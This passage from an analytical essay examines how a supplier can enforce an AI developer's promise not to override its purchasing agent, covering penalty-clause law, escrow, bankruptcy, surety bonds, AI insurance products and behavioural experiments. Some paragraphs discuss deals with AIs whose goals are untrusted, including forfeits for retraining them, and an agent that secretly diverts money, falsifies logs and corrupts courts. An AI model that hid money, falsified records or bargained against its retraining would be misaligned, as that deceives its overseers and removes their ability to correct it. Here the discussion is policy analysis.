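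Rieble calls this doubling absurd because it restores the protection that the commercial code excludes. He would have struck down the whole clause as immoral. But the benchmark is reassuring for the supplier. If a German court thought $30 million was appropriate, the limit would be around $60 million, and the $45.5 million stake would stand.

That holds for negotiated contracts. The law is stricter when the forfeit is in standard terms, such as those an agent platform might set for thousands of developers. The same federal court (Bundesgerichtshof, 2016) rejected a pharmaceutical company's claim for a penalty against a wholesaler, holding that a flat penalty in standard terms has to be appropriate even for the least serious breach it would typically cover. A platform that charged the same amount for a day's interruption as for abandoning a contract would probably collect nothing.

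German law also limits which events can trigger the penalty. Rieble argues that a true contractual penalty depends on fault, so a builder cannot owe one for delays caused by the weather. A clause that charged the developer whenever orders stopped, even after a crash the developer could not have prevented, would have to be a guarantee rather than a contractual penalty.

Legal systems also differ on whether a creditor can recover losses above the agreed sum. Max-EuP's *Penalty Clauses*, from an encyclopedia of European private law, notes that German law preserves the creditor's right to claim further damages. French courts award exactly the agreed sum unless they use their power to adjust it. If the contract set a reduced charge of $17.75 million for a reported override, a supplier in Germany might therefore sue for the rest of its $40 million loss and undo the discount for reporting. The contract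 would have to exclude that claim.

Developers and suppliers in different countries can usually choose which law governs their contract. English or German law would suit a supplier that wants a large stake better than Illinois law. The parties could also adopt international model rules. The CISG Advisory Council, a group of scholars who interpret the UN convention on international sales, observes that most such rules since 1983 have dropped the distinction between penalties and liquidated damages. These rules uphold every agreed sum but allow a court to reduce an excessive one.

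### Drafting around the rule

Under English law, courts may refuse to enforce the penalty even if the developer has paid it in advance. The UK Supreme Court confirmed that a deposit given as security for performance can still be a penalty when the other side keeps it. In sales of land, judges let sellers keep a customary deposit of 10%, but in a Jamaican case they refused to let a seller keep 25%. AI agents have no customary deposit, and large platforms could not easily create one, because the judges in the Jamaican case would not let a powerful class of sellers set the standard by its own practice.

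American courts can also limit what the holder of a bond keeps. Casebriefs summarizes a New York dispute in which developers had posted a $100,000 bond and agreed to pay $200 for each day that six apartment buildings were late. The buildings were more than 500 days late, and the city claimed the entire bond. The trial court would not grant the city judgment without a trial. According to the summary, a penalty is unenforceable without statutory authority. This suggests that a legislature could make penal bonds for AI agents enforceable by statute.

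A California rule relieves a party from a forfeiture if it fully compensates the other side. According to the Daily Journal, the rule doesn't apply to a grossly negligent, willful or fraudulent breach. An override is willful whether the developer does it for profit or for safety, so even a developer that stopped a dangerous agent might not get this relief.

Paying in advance still helps the supplier in practice. If a neutral holder or a smart contract has already released the money, the developer must sue and show that the sum was excessive. Some developers will decide that a lawsuit is not worth the expense.

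Prepaying for the valves is safer than paying a deposit. English judges have held that the penalty rule does not cover instalments of the price that have become the seller's property outright, though they may sometimes grant the buyer relief from losing those instalments. The developer could pay $40 million at the start and have the supplier credit part of it against each month's order. If the developer stopped ordering, it would lose whatever had not yet been credited. In Massachusetts, however, a buyer in breach can recover payments that exceed what the seller is entitled to keep.

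When the developer is the seller, as when its agent promises computing capacity, the customer can hold back part of the price until the end. The buyer of Makdessi's company did something similar.

Another approach is to give the developer the option to override its agent at any time by paying a fee of $45.5 million. In English law, this can take the fee outside the penalty rule. If the contract does not oblige the developer to leave its agent alone, an override is not a breach, and the fee is the price of something the developer chose to buy. The UK Supreme Court lists similar terms that lie outside the rule, including fees for ending a contract early and "take or pay" clauses, under which a buyer pays for a minimum quantity whether or not it takes delivery. Judges look at the substance of a term, so relabeling a penalty as a fee is not enough.

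The same drafting is riskier elsewhere. Carborundum's guarantee worked much like a take-or-pay clause, but Posner still judged it by the size of the payment it required. In a 2012 case about bank fees for bounced cheques, Australia's highest court ruled that a charge can be a penalty even when nobody has broken the contract.

Structuring the fee as the price of an option also makes it harder to enforce a higher charge for secret overrides. Suppose the developer owes $17.75 million for an open override and $45.5 million for a secret one. One of the traditional English tests treats a clause as penal if the only breach is a failure to pay money and the clause demands more than the amount unpaid. The developer would argue that its only breach was failing to pay the $17.75 million. The contract should therefore include a separate duty to report overrides, so that the supplier can argue that the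 larger sum protects its interest in being told.

Courts are probably less likely to enforce the penalty if the money goes to a charity. None of the cases above involved payment to an outsider, so it is hard to be sure, but the payment would not compensate the supplier for anything. The supplier could also claim its own damages, and the developer might then owe $85.5 million for causing a loss of $40 million. English law offers the best chance of enforcement because its test compares the burden on the developer with the supplier's interest in performance, which can exist even if the supplier doesn't receive the money. Under article 1209 of the French Civil Code, someone who obtains a promise for a third party's benefit may personally demand that the promisor perform it, so the supplier could force the developer to pay the charity.

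### If the developer goes bankrupt

Other creditors have an interest in the stake too. Posner notes that a penalty clause increases their risk and makes bankruptcy more likely. He gives these points little weight, since the law does little to stop businesses from taking risks. But once a company has failed, its creditors will want as much of its money as they can get.

If the developer has only promised to pay damages, the supplier usually has to share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. If these creditors receive 20 cents on the dollar, a valid claim for $45.5 million is worth $9.1 million. Putting the money in a separate account helps little if the account still belongs to the developer.

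Money in a properly drafted escrow is safer. The developer has only a right to get the money back if it keeps its promise, and its creditors generally cannot claim a better right than the developer had. The supplier's claim is strongest if the override happened, and the fact-finder confirmed it, before the bankruptcy. In the United States, bankruptcy halts most attempts to collect from the debtor, so a cautious escrow company may wait for a judge's permission before it pays.

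A smart contract would pay out immediately, but a court could still order the supplier to return the money. Deposits made shortly before a bankruptcy are most at risk, because insolvency law often lets creditors reverse payments from that period that favored one of them. A stake posted when the contract begins is therefore safer than one the developer tops up as its revenue grows.

Bankruptcy also puts an administrator in charge of the developer's decisions. An administrator who switches the agent off to save money has no interest in the developer's reputation and has good reason to challenge the stake as an unenforceable penalty. The contract should specify whether such a shutdown counts as an override. A guarantee from a solvent bank or surety avoids much of this trouble.

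### Who could sue

If the supplier is a company, it can sue on its own contract even if an AI agent negotiated on its behalf, provided the contract names the company as the party.

If the promise is instead made to an AI, the AI could not take the developer to court for breaking it, because the law does not recognize an AI as a person with rights. A developer might want to make such a promise to a system whose goals it does not trust, offering the system something later in return for safe and useful work now.

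*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo and Weil, 2025) suggests that the developer sign separate contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the developer, which gives the developer something in return and so helps make the contract binding. The developer agrees to pay each of them if the AI does the work safely and would spend the money acceptably. They promise the AI that they will spend the payment, or any court settlement, as it wishes.

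That last promise is not enforceable. The AI has to trust the people it names, but it does not have to trust the developer or hope that a court will side with a machine against a human. The proposal's list of candidates includes Wei Dai and Paul Christiano, whose argument about corrigible agents started from a similar problem. The AI would probably want people in several countries to avoid depending on one legal system.

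The most serious objection from readers of the proposal may be that the AI cannot check whether the contracts exist, since the developer controls what it sees and could show it forgeries. Nardo agreed that this was a big problem without a clever solution. An AI that works freely on the internet would be harder to deceive, because faking a video call with a trusted person takes more effort than faking an email. But such an AI is also harder to monitor.

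The people holding the contracts might keep the money. One reader suggested putting it in escrow, with the trusted people deciding only whether the AI had met the conditions. The developer would then have to pay at the start, although the money could be held in an index fund. Another reader, a lawyer, worried that the developer could bankrupt the contract holders or quietly settle with them, and suggested that the holders put their own assets at stake. A quiet settlement poses the same danger as a secret refund from a charity, except that the victim here cannot investigate.

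Others objected to the whole idea. Some feared it would encourage blackmail or give a manipulative AI a group of prominent people to target. Another pointed out that an AI may gain more by breaking the deal than the developer could offer. Nardo replied that the proposal is for systems not yet powerful enough to take control. Nardo also conceded that today's AIs lack the lasting identity and intentions that a multi-year deal requires. Nardo had come to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less from legal or technical mechanisms.

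The penalty rule creates a further difficulty if the developer promises not to retrain the AI. No court would call a payment for completed work a penalty, because it is an ordinary debt, but a forfeit for retraining could be one, since the contract holders lose nothing when the developer retrains the AI. Under the American test, almost any sum would be too large. The clause most likely to be enforced is an option under English law that lets the developer retrain the AI whenever it likes if it pays the contract holders a fee.

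### Agents that break the law, and slow courts

All of this assumes the courts will still work when the supplier needs them. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who writes about AI policy, argues that capable agents willing to break the law would undermine promises made before those agents existed. In his example, two companies consider sharing the profits from advanced AI if both take safety precautions. One might later build an agent whose goal is to maximize the value of the company's shares. That agent could create another to earn money secretly and send it straight to the shareholders, bypassing the company that owed a share of the profits. It could also corrupt the legal process. The other company, foreseeing this, would probably refuse the deal.

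In the production-line contract, such an agent could move the developer's assets out of reach or falsify its logs. A posted stake protects well against the first danger but not the second. If false records reduced the supplier's chance of proving an override from 50% to 20%, the developer would keep its promise only about 43% of the time, and restoring 75% confidence would require a stake of about $129 million.

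As a remedy, O'Keefe proposes that each side agree to have all its advanced agents built to follow the law and treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector would check the agents under a duty of confidentiality. In any dispute, neither side could use an AI system unless the other had equal access to it. This is meant to stop one company from winning with a superhuman AI lawyer. O'Keefe accepts that the agreement would be imperfect. The supplier also could not rely on it until developers knew how to build an agent that reliably follows the law.

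Even honest courts may be too slow. The buyer of Makdessi's company sued in December 2010 and won in November 2015, after losing in the Court of Appeal. Most cases end sooner, but a developer with a good argument about penalties has reason to keep litigating. If it can earn 8% a year on the money in the meantime, owing $45.5 million in five years is equivalent to paying about $31 million today. Unless the court adds interest, that delay alone lowers the supplier's confidence from 75% to about 64%.

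Having the holder release the stake on the fact-finder's decision shifts the burden of waiting for a court to the developer, as long as the contract leaves any dispute over the stake's size for later. But the developer may have replaced the agent several times before a judge hears the case, so whoever has the copy of the original agent should keep it and the agent's records until the case is over.

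## What insurers and sureties would cover

A supplier that doesn't want to depend on slow courts or on the developer's solvency could ask for a third party to guarantee the promise. Insurance companies sell both liability insurance and surety bonds, which would look similar to the supplier, but only a surety bond suits a promise not to override an agent.

### Why liability insurance fits badly

Insurers mostly sell protection against accidents. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list six conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses should be random and independent and that the customer should not cause them on purpose. An opportunistic override meets none of these requirements. The developer chooses when to override, and a fall in valve prices that tempts one buyer to leave its contract tempts the others at the same time.

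Section 533 of California's Insurance Code (reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code*) exempts insurers from paying for losses that their customers cause wilfully, but not for those caused by negligence. The California Supreme Court's *Century-National Ins. v. Garcia* confirms that this exclusion applies even to policies that don't mention it.

The California Supreme Court's *J. C. Penney Casualty Ins. Co. v. M. K* (1991) shows how hard it is to avoid this rule by claiming negligence. A man had sexually abused a neighbor's child. The child and her mother dropped their claims of intentional wrongdoing, went to trial on negligence alone and won $500,000. Although the man said he had meant no harm, the court held that his homeowner's insurer did not have to pay, because the act was itself the harm. It said section 533 was meant to discourage wilful wrongs, and noted that negligence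 and even recklessness remain insurable.

Hasan, in *Alleged Willful Conduct Enough to Bar Coverage Under California Insurance Code*, describes a 2023 case closer to a commercial contract dispute than that one, in which a talent agency was sued for intentionally interfering with contracts. A federal court held that the claim was uninsurable because it necessarily alleged a wilful act. The court also refused cover for other claims in the lawsuit that did not necessarily allege wilful conduct, because they were too intertwined with the one that did. A developer that breaks its own contract commits a different wrong, but the same reasoning would probably apply. If the supplier sued over both the override and the developer's sloppy records, the insurer might well refuse to pay for either.

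Suppose the developer retrains its agent to write better emails and accidentally makes it forget the agreed price. A careless override like this is much closer to what a software company's usual policy, technology errors and omissions insurance, is for. Such policies cover "negligent acts, errors, or omissions", according to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, although some insurers now exclude errors made by AI.

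### One claim, several instruments

Suppose the developer in the production-line contract overrides its agent at the start, the supplier loses $40 million, including its expected profit, and the fact-finder confirms the override. The table shows how each instrument would treat this claim. It assumes that a bankrupt developer's creditors receive 20 cents on the dollar and that the insurance policy has a $1 million deductible. The last column gives the chance that a solvent developer keeps its promise, again assuming an even chance that an override is proved and $10 million of other business at risk.

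| Instrument | Supplier receives, developer solvent | Supplier receives, developer bankrupt | Solvent developer loses | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted bond of $45.5m | $45.5m | $45.5m | $45.5m | 75% |
| Liquidated damages of $45.5m, if enforceable | $45.5m | $9.1m | $45.5m | 75% |
| Surety bond covering the actual loss | $40m | $40m | $40m plus costs | 71% |
| Liability insurance, insurer refuses to pay | $40m | $8m | $40m | 71% |
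| Liability insurance, insurer pays | $40m | $39m | $1m | 24% |

If the insurer refuses to pay, the supplier is no better off than with no third party behind the promise. If the insurer pays, the supplier gets its money, but the developer has almost no reason left to keep the promise. With no stake at all, the developer would keep it 22% of the time. Because the policy encourages overrides, the premium would have to cover an average payout of about $14.8 million, more than the $10 million the supplier hopes to gain from the contract. The premium wouldn't deter the developer either, since the developer pays it whether or not it overrides.

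The surety bond protects the supplier if the developer goes bankrupt, and it still deters the developer from defaulting because the surety recovers what it paid from the developer. A surety can therefore guarantee against a deliberate default, such as a builder walking off the job. The purpose of section 533 also hardly applies here, because the developer still pays for its wilful act and the bond protects the supplier, which did nothing wrong.

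This depends on the surety recovering the money from the developer. Suppose the developer could repay only a fifth of the $40 million. It would then stand to lose $8 million and would keep its promise only about 36% of the time. The surety would lose around $10 million on average, so no surety would knowingly offer such a bond at an ordinary price. It would demand collateral, perhaps for the full amount, and the developer would in effect be posting its own bond and paying a fee on top. A surety bond therefore saves money mainly for developers that are already solvent.

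A surety bond could save those developers a lot of money. If the surety recovers 90% of what it pays out, its average loss is about $0.6 million. Even after adding its expenses and profit, it could charge much less than the $3.2 million a year the developer would give up by depositing $40 million.

### What an underwriter could add

An underwriter is the person or firm that decides whether to take on a risk and at what price. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that underwriters can act as private regulators. They can require customers to meet safety standards, inspect or monitor those customers, and charge less for safer practices. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells these services, but finished the underlying research before joining.

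Inspection would probably be the most useful of these tools for a non-override promise. A surety could refuse to issue a bond unless the developer registered fingerprints of its model and left a copy of the original agent with a third party. Overrides would then be easier to prove, so a smaller bond would be enough.

The supplier would also learn something from the surety's price. Li's work on hidden wealth suggested that a supplier should assume the worst about anything it can't see, but it can see a $40 million bond from a surety that has examined the developer's accounts. The price is an imprecise signal, though, because it combines the developer's temptation to override with its ability to repay the surety. A rich developer that is very likely to override might still get a cheap bond.

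Estimating how tempted a developer would be to override its agent takes different skills from those AI insurers are now developing. Trout points out that insurers can cheaply test live AI systems by attacking them, which makes up for some of the missing data on past losses. But testing a purchasing agent can't show what its developer will do when the price of valves falls. The underwriter would have to study the valve market, the developer's finances and its other contracts, much as a bank does before making a loan.

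Conditions can also leave the supplier unpaid. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, explains that a company's statements about its AI governance in an insurance application can become warranties. If one turns out to be untrue, the insurer may deny a claim. A developer planning an override is quite likely to have exaggerated its controls, so the bond should require the surety to pay the supplier even if the developer lied to get the bond.

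### What an underwriter could spoil

A surety would rather not pay $40 million and then have to recover it from the developer, so it has a reason to keep the agent running. It might require its consent before any shutdown, or refuse to issue bonds to a developer that had stopped an agent before. Suppose that losing access to bonds would cost the developer another $20 million. If the developer bears a tenth of any harm, it would then stop a dangerous agent only once the expected harm reached $700 million, instead of $500 million under the $40 million bond alone. The bond contract should prohibit the consent requirement and any retaliation for a safety override.

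An insurer that covers the harm the agent does to outsiders would want the developer to override a dangerous agent, even if that breaks the promise the surety has guaranteed. Trout gives the example of a company that insures a whole neighborhood against fire. It gains more from a fire-resistant house than the owner does, because it also pays if the fire spreads. By the same logic, a company that sold the developer both the surety bond and liability insurance for its agent would have to weigh what it would pay for a broken promise against what it might pay for the harm the agent could do.

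That works only if the liability policy is large enough. Take the earlier example of a 5% chance that the agent causes $5 billion of harm. If the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer's expected loss from leaving the agent running is $2.5 million. Stopping the agent costs the insurer $4 million if it recovers 90% of the $40 million bond, so it would prefer to leave the agent running. The policy limit would have to exceed $80 million for stopping the agent to cost the insurer less.

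An underwriter could also weaken the evidence. Trout describes cyber insurers supplying lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. If a surety's lawyers did something similar and the chance of proving an override fell from 50% to 40%, a $45.5 million stake would provide 67% confidence instead of 75%. The fact-finder should therefore not work for the surety.

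One promising use of insurance is to cover only safety overrides. Product recall insurance already pays for a deliberate decision that a newly discovered danger makes necessary. A similar policy could reimburse the developer for the $40 million once an evaluator confirmed that the agent had been dangerous. The developer would then lose only its other business, and would stop the agent at $100 million of expected harm instead of $500 million. The supplier would still receive its money.

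A developer that wanted cheaper valves might pretend its agent was dangerous. Hiding an override costs the developer $25 million on average. Faking a safety reason costs it $50 million if the evaluator rejects the claim, and at best nothing if the evaluator accepts it. Faking a reason is therefore no better for the developer than hiding the override, as long as the evaluator rejects at least half the false claims, which seems achievable.

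It is unclear whether section 533 would allow such a policy, since a safety override is still deliberate. But California courts do not apply the section to every deliberate act. *California Insurance Code Section 533 Does Not Necessarily Bar Coverage* reports a 2023 ruling that the section did not bar coverage for a city sued by its police officers over retaliatory discipline. A developer that stopped a dangerous agent would seem to have a more sympathetic case.

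### The market in 2025 and 2026

General insurance policies are becoming less likely to cover AI. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that since January 2026, a standard industry form has let US insurers exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies) found that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage from AI. Allen argues that insurers are in effect regulating AI by withdrawing from it, and proposes government measures to build an insurance market that would speed up adoption.

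Insurers are pulling back from AI coverage unevenly. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, and only some were discussing exclusions. An AIUC study that Rosanes describes estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies that neither include nor exclude it. AIUC sells an alternative to those policies, so it has an interest in a high figure.

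One case that worries cyber insurers is an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision. Some may classify this as outside cyber insurance because there was no attack. An override by new instructions would look much the same from outside, since the purchasing agent would be doing exactly what its developer told it to do.

Several firms now sell cover specifically for AI, and their triggers all concern something going wrong with an AI system:

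| Provider | What leads to a payment | Does a decision to override count? |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Harm from an agent, such as false information, unauthorized actions or leaked data | Not among the stated triggers |
| Cowbell | An "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without approval or drifting | Not among the stated triggers |
| Harbor | Risk that remains after its software has blocked an agent's bad decisions | Not part of the stated purpose |
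| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that performs worse than its seller guaranteed | Not among the stated triggers |

AIUC, which Fortune (2025) profiled at its launch, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to take out an insurance policy based on that standard, after its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The tests covered dangers such as false statements and manipulation by outsiders. They measured how the agents behave, not whether ElevenLabs would let them keep a promise that had become expensive.

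Cowbell's policy for small businesses is the most detailed. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, gives examples of its triggers, such as a payment agent that releases money without human approval. Several triggers involve an agent escaping its owner's control, whereas an override is the owner using that control. The supplier might get nothing from such a policy even if the agent failed by accident, because the liability claims Bacudo lists include discrimination, copyright infringement, injury and property damage, but not a supplier's lost orders.

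Harbor is a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in October 2026. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), it wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions in advance and cover the remaining risk with its own money. If Harbor's software blocked a $50 order for $40 valves as a bad decision, the supplier would lose the order even though nobody at the developer had intervened. A contract containing a non-override promise should therefore count a block by the developer's own monitoring service as an override.

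Munich Re's product is the closest in form to what the supplier needs. The seller of an AI system guarantees the system's performance to a customer, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. But the product covers models that underperform, and Munich Re designed it mainly for drift, in which a model gradually gets worse as conditions diverge from those in its training data.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, but the threats did not include a developer's decision to override its own agent. Their study relies on insurers' public statements, so it could miss individual contracts with broader coverage. However, insurers have long refused to cover intentional acts, so an unpublished clause covering overrides is unlikely.

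The greater danger is that an insurer pays for an override by mistake. A developer could retrain its purchasing agent to reject more deliveries and then report the change as drift or unstable behavior, both of which are triggers under Cowbell's policy. If the insurer believed the report and covered the supplier's claim, it would be paying for the developer's breach of contract. A non-override contract should require the developer to repay any insurance money it receives for an event the fact-finder later judges to be an override.

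The largest developers may not buy this kind of cover. Trout notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance, and expects major AI companies to insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent. A captive still deters the developer from breaking its promise, because the loss stays within the group. But it protects the supplier from the developer's bankruptcy only if the captive holds enough money and the parent can't take it back.

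### Catastrophe bonds

Some researchers propose adapting catastrophe bonds to cover harms too large for ordinary insurers. Insurers use these bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists them as one possible way to cover disasters caused by advanced AI, along with government support and a mutual insurer owned by the developers.

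In one design, called an AI risk bond, investors put their money in escrow for a few years. The developer defines a harmful event in advance, such as its AI system departing from its stated safety policies and causing damage. If the event happens, some or all of the money goes to the victims. Otherwise the investors get it back with interest. Auditors rate the developer's risk management, and investors demand more interest from developers that look dangerous or disclose little.

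The developer that posts a $45.5 million bond loses its own money when it overrides its agent, but one that sells an AI risk bond loses its investors' money. That developer's incentive to be careful comes mostly before the sale, when it wants a low interest rate. Afterwards, it risks only its reputation and the price of its next bond.

This may be acceptable for accidents, which the developer can't choose to cause, but it would fail for opportunistic overrides. If a $45.5 million bond paid out whenever the supplier proved an override, the developer would risk only its $10 million of other business and would override 78% of the time. Investors would lose their money about 39% of the time. If they could earn 4% safely elsewhere, they would want about 43% a year, paid whether or not an override was proven. That is $19.5 million, compared with the $3.6 million it costs the developer to post the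 money itself.

Nobody has yet issued a catastrophe bond for the failure of a widely used AI model. Leung and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an accepted trigger, since an outage or the withdrawal of a model may not closely match what customers lose. A bond triggered by either event would also cover many safety overrides, because a developer that finds a serious danger will often suspend its model or return to an older version. Since investors bear the loss, the bond could compensate customers for the shutdown without making the developer pay for ordering it.

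## Experiments with deposits, fines and paid promises

The percentages in the earlier examples assume a developer that does whatever pays best. But many people keep promises they could profitably break, and some break a promise more readily once breaking it has a price. Researchers have studied both tendencies in experiments, mostly with small sums of money, and have recently put language models in similar situations.

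### Posting a hostage

Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, let students post a small bond, or "hostage", before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Raub and Buskens (2006), in *Spieltheoretische Modellierungen und empirische Anwendungen in der Soziologie*, report that the experimenters had programmed the partner's moves, but that the 73 participants, all from Utrecht University, each believed they were playing against an anonymous fellow participant.

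Each player got 8 guilders if both cooperated and 4 if both cheated. A player who cheated a cooperator got 10 and left the victim with 2. In a first round without bonds, 74% of the participants cheated, and so did the programmed partner. Before the second round, each participant could hand the experimenter a bond of 4 guilders. Three groups played under different rules:

| When a player loses the bond | Who receives it | Participants who posted |
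|---|---|---|
| Whenever that player cheats | Nobody | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| When that player cheats a partner who cooperates | Nobody | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| When that player cheats after both have posted | The partner | 25 of 28 (89%) |

Under the first rule, it is a mistake to be the only player who posts a bond. The partner has nothing at stake and will cheat, so the player who posted can either cooperate and get 2 guilders, or cheat too, lose the bond and end up with nothing. Game theory predicts that nobody will post, and few participants did. Under the other two rules, it can be rational for both players to post and then cooperate.

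If both players posted bonds, the second and third rules differed only in what a player got for cooperating with a cheat. The victim got 2 guilders under the second rule and 6 under the third, which also gave them the cheat's bond. The large difference in how many people posted bonds is therefore fairly good evidence that compensation matters, although the groups were small. This evidence supports paying the forfeit to the supplier.

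The second group also faced a decision somewhat like the supplier's. The 11 participants who had posted learned that their partner had posted too, and then had to decide whether to cooperate. If they cooperated and their partner cheated, they would get 2 guilders instead of the 4 they would have got by cheating too. Ten of the 11 cooperated, but they had already chosen to post, so they may have been unusually trusting.

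The experiment was also easier than the developer's situation because the experimenter saw every move. A player could gain 2 guilders by cheating a cooperator, and the bond was twice that amount. If the experimenter had caught only half the cheats, as in the production-line example, the bond would have only just removed the profit.

The production-line contract is closer to a trust game than to a prisoner's dilemma, where both players can cheat. Once the supplier has built, only the developer is tempted to cheat. In a trust game, one player decides whether to trust the other with something valuable, and the other decides whether to abuse that trust. Snijders and Buskens studied hostages in this setting in 2001. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, cites their work as part of the evidence that hostages have a strong effect on trust and cooperation when they compensate the victim.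 Raub expects compensation to matter most where things often go wrong without anyone cheating. That would apply to an agent that sometimes crashes, provided the contract compensates the supplier for crashes as well as overrides.

Deposits could also support agreements among many parties. Salizzoni and colleagues list several proposals for international environmental agreements, including one by McEvoy and colleagues (2025) in which each country would post a single stake before the agreement began. But each country would both post a deposit and rely on the others' deposits, so even a successful test would provide little evidence about a supplier that relies on a bond without posting one.

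### A promise that is already paid for

Kritikos and Tan (2005), in *Indenture as a Commitment Device in Self-Enforced Contracts*, tested the older device of tearing a banknote in two. The buyer gives the seller one half before the work and the other half afterwards. Neither half is worth anything alone, so the buyer saves nothing by keeping the second.

In the experiment, the buyer tore a 20-mark note. The service cost the seller 5 to 15 marks to provide and was worth 25 to 40 marks to the buyer, depending on the session. Participants played seven rounds with randomly chosen, anonymous partners. Cooperation was high and stable, and over time the torn note did significantly better than a control game in which the buyer could pay half the price in advance without tearing a note.

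This resembles the valve case with the full $600,000 in escrow, where the developer has already paid the money and saves nothing by breaking its promise. Even so, some deals in the experiment failed. A seller who did the work would lose money if the buyer withheld the second half out of malice, and Kritikos and Tan found that expected losses from uncooperative partners limited how well the device worked. A supplier might likewise hesitate to build a production line even if the developer would earn nothing from an override. This is a reason to set the stake somewhat higher than the amount needed to cancel the developer's profit.

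### When a fine becomes a price

Kritikos and Tan also considered whether a financial incentive might weaken people's own willingness to cooperate, and cited work by Gneezy and Rustichini as evidence that this can happen. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six centers fined parents 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centers about doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine.

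Parents may have felt bad about keeping the teachers waiting until the fine let them pay for the extra time. Or they may not have known what would happen if they came late, and concluded from the $3 fine that it was nothing serious. The study shows that a small penalty can be worse than none, but it covered ten centers in one city and tested a single small fine, so it cannot show how parents would have responded to a fine of $100.

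Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, similarly found that people were more willing to break a contract for profit when it specified the damages. Wilkinson-Ryan's explanation is that people treat a payment written into the contract differently from one the law would impose anyway. If both sides have agreed on a sum, a party that breaches and pays can feel it is still keeping to what they agreed.

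Wilkinson-Ryan's *Demand for Breach* measured how much money it takes to overcome people's reluctance to break a deal. In the first of two studies, also described in Wilkinson-Ryan's *Incentives to Breach*, participants played a modified trust game and could earn increasing amounts by breaking a deal with an anonymous partner. Of the participants, 27.9% refused even the highest payout, 18.6% would break the deal for any profit, and the rest required an amount in between. An online questionnaire that asked people to imagine themselves as buyers or sellers gave consistent results.

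Suppose that, because of this reluctance, the developer's managers in the production-line example would need an extra $10 million before they broke their word. Unlike the forfeit, this reluctance deters them even from an override that nobody could prove. With no stake, the developer overrides only for gains above $15 million and keeps its promise about 53% of the time, compared with 22% for a developer that cares only about money.

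Suppose the contract adds a $10 million forfeit and the managers come to see an override as something they can pay for. The developer will then override for any gain above $10 million, and it keeps its promise only about 39% of the time. The forfeit has to reach $20 million before the promise is as reliable as it was with no forfeit. The full $45.5 million stake still gives 75% confidence, though it would give about 85% if the managers were still reluctant to override.

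These figures assume that the forfeit removes all the reluctance, which is probably too pessimistic, but they suggest that a token stake is a bad idea. A platform that required every developer to post $1,000, whatever its agents had promised, might get more overrides than one that required nothing.

It is unclear how reluctant an AI company is to break a promise, and so how much of that reluctance a penalty could remove. The participants in these experiments were individuals, and a company's lawyers and finance staff may already treat a breach as a cost. But engineers would have to carry out the override, and some might object to deceiving a supplier. Participants in the hostage experiment also had little reluctance to lose, since most had cheated in the round without bonds.

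*The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages* (Depoorter, Freund and Hoeppner, 2017) reports an experiment on a downside of fixing damages in advance. In *Ben Depoorter on the Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages*, Ellias illustrates the problem with a plumber who can make a lasting repair or a temporary one, while the homeowner cannot judge the work when it is done. Subtle retraining is just as hard for the supplier to judge, so preventing it depends more on the developer's conscience. A clause fixing damages might weaken that conscience, so hidden overrides may be the most vulnerable to this effect.

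The contract's wording probably matters. An option to override the agent for a fee may avoid the English rule against penalties. But by Wilkinson-Ryan's reasoning, it is the worst wording for preserving a sense of obligation, because the developer's staff would read it as permission to override. A clause that defines an override as a breach would preserve that sense better, but a court may be less willing to enforce it.

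People can still see a promise backed by collateral as a moral obligation, rather than a choice between keeping it and losing the collateral. Someone who stops paying a mortgage can lose the house, much as a developer can lose its bond. Seiler (2016), in *Do Liquidated Damages Clauses Affect Strategic Mortgage Default Morality?*, cites studies in which 80% to 90% of the public considered it immoral to stop paying a mortgage one could afford. People who hold that opinion may still default themselves.

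Depoorter and colleagues note that fixed damages may help people break contracts when doing so is efficient, because moral concerns no longer hold them back. Likewise, a developer's staff might stop a dangerous agent sooner if the contract said they were free to do so. The contract could therefore describe an override as a permitted choice with a price if the developer reports it, and as a breach of trust if the developer hides it.

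### Language models that write their own contracts

If the supplier uses an AI agent, that agent may have to judge the developer's bond. The closest evidence is CoopEval, the benchmark in which Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts between language models. They had six models from 2024 and 2025 play four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. They told every model to maximize its own points and ran every combination of models three times. The models made more than 50,000 decisions across all the mechanisms tested.

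In the contract version, each model first proposed a contract that set payments between the players based on their actions in the game. The models then voted for any proposals they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each model could accept or reject the winning contract before playing. The contract could only move points between players.

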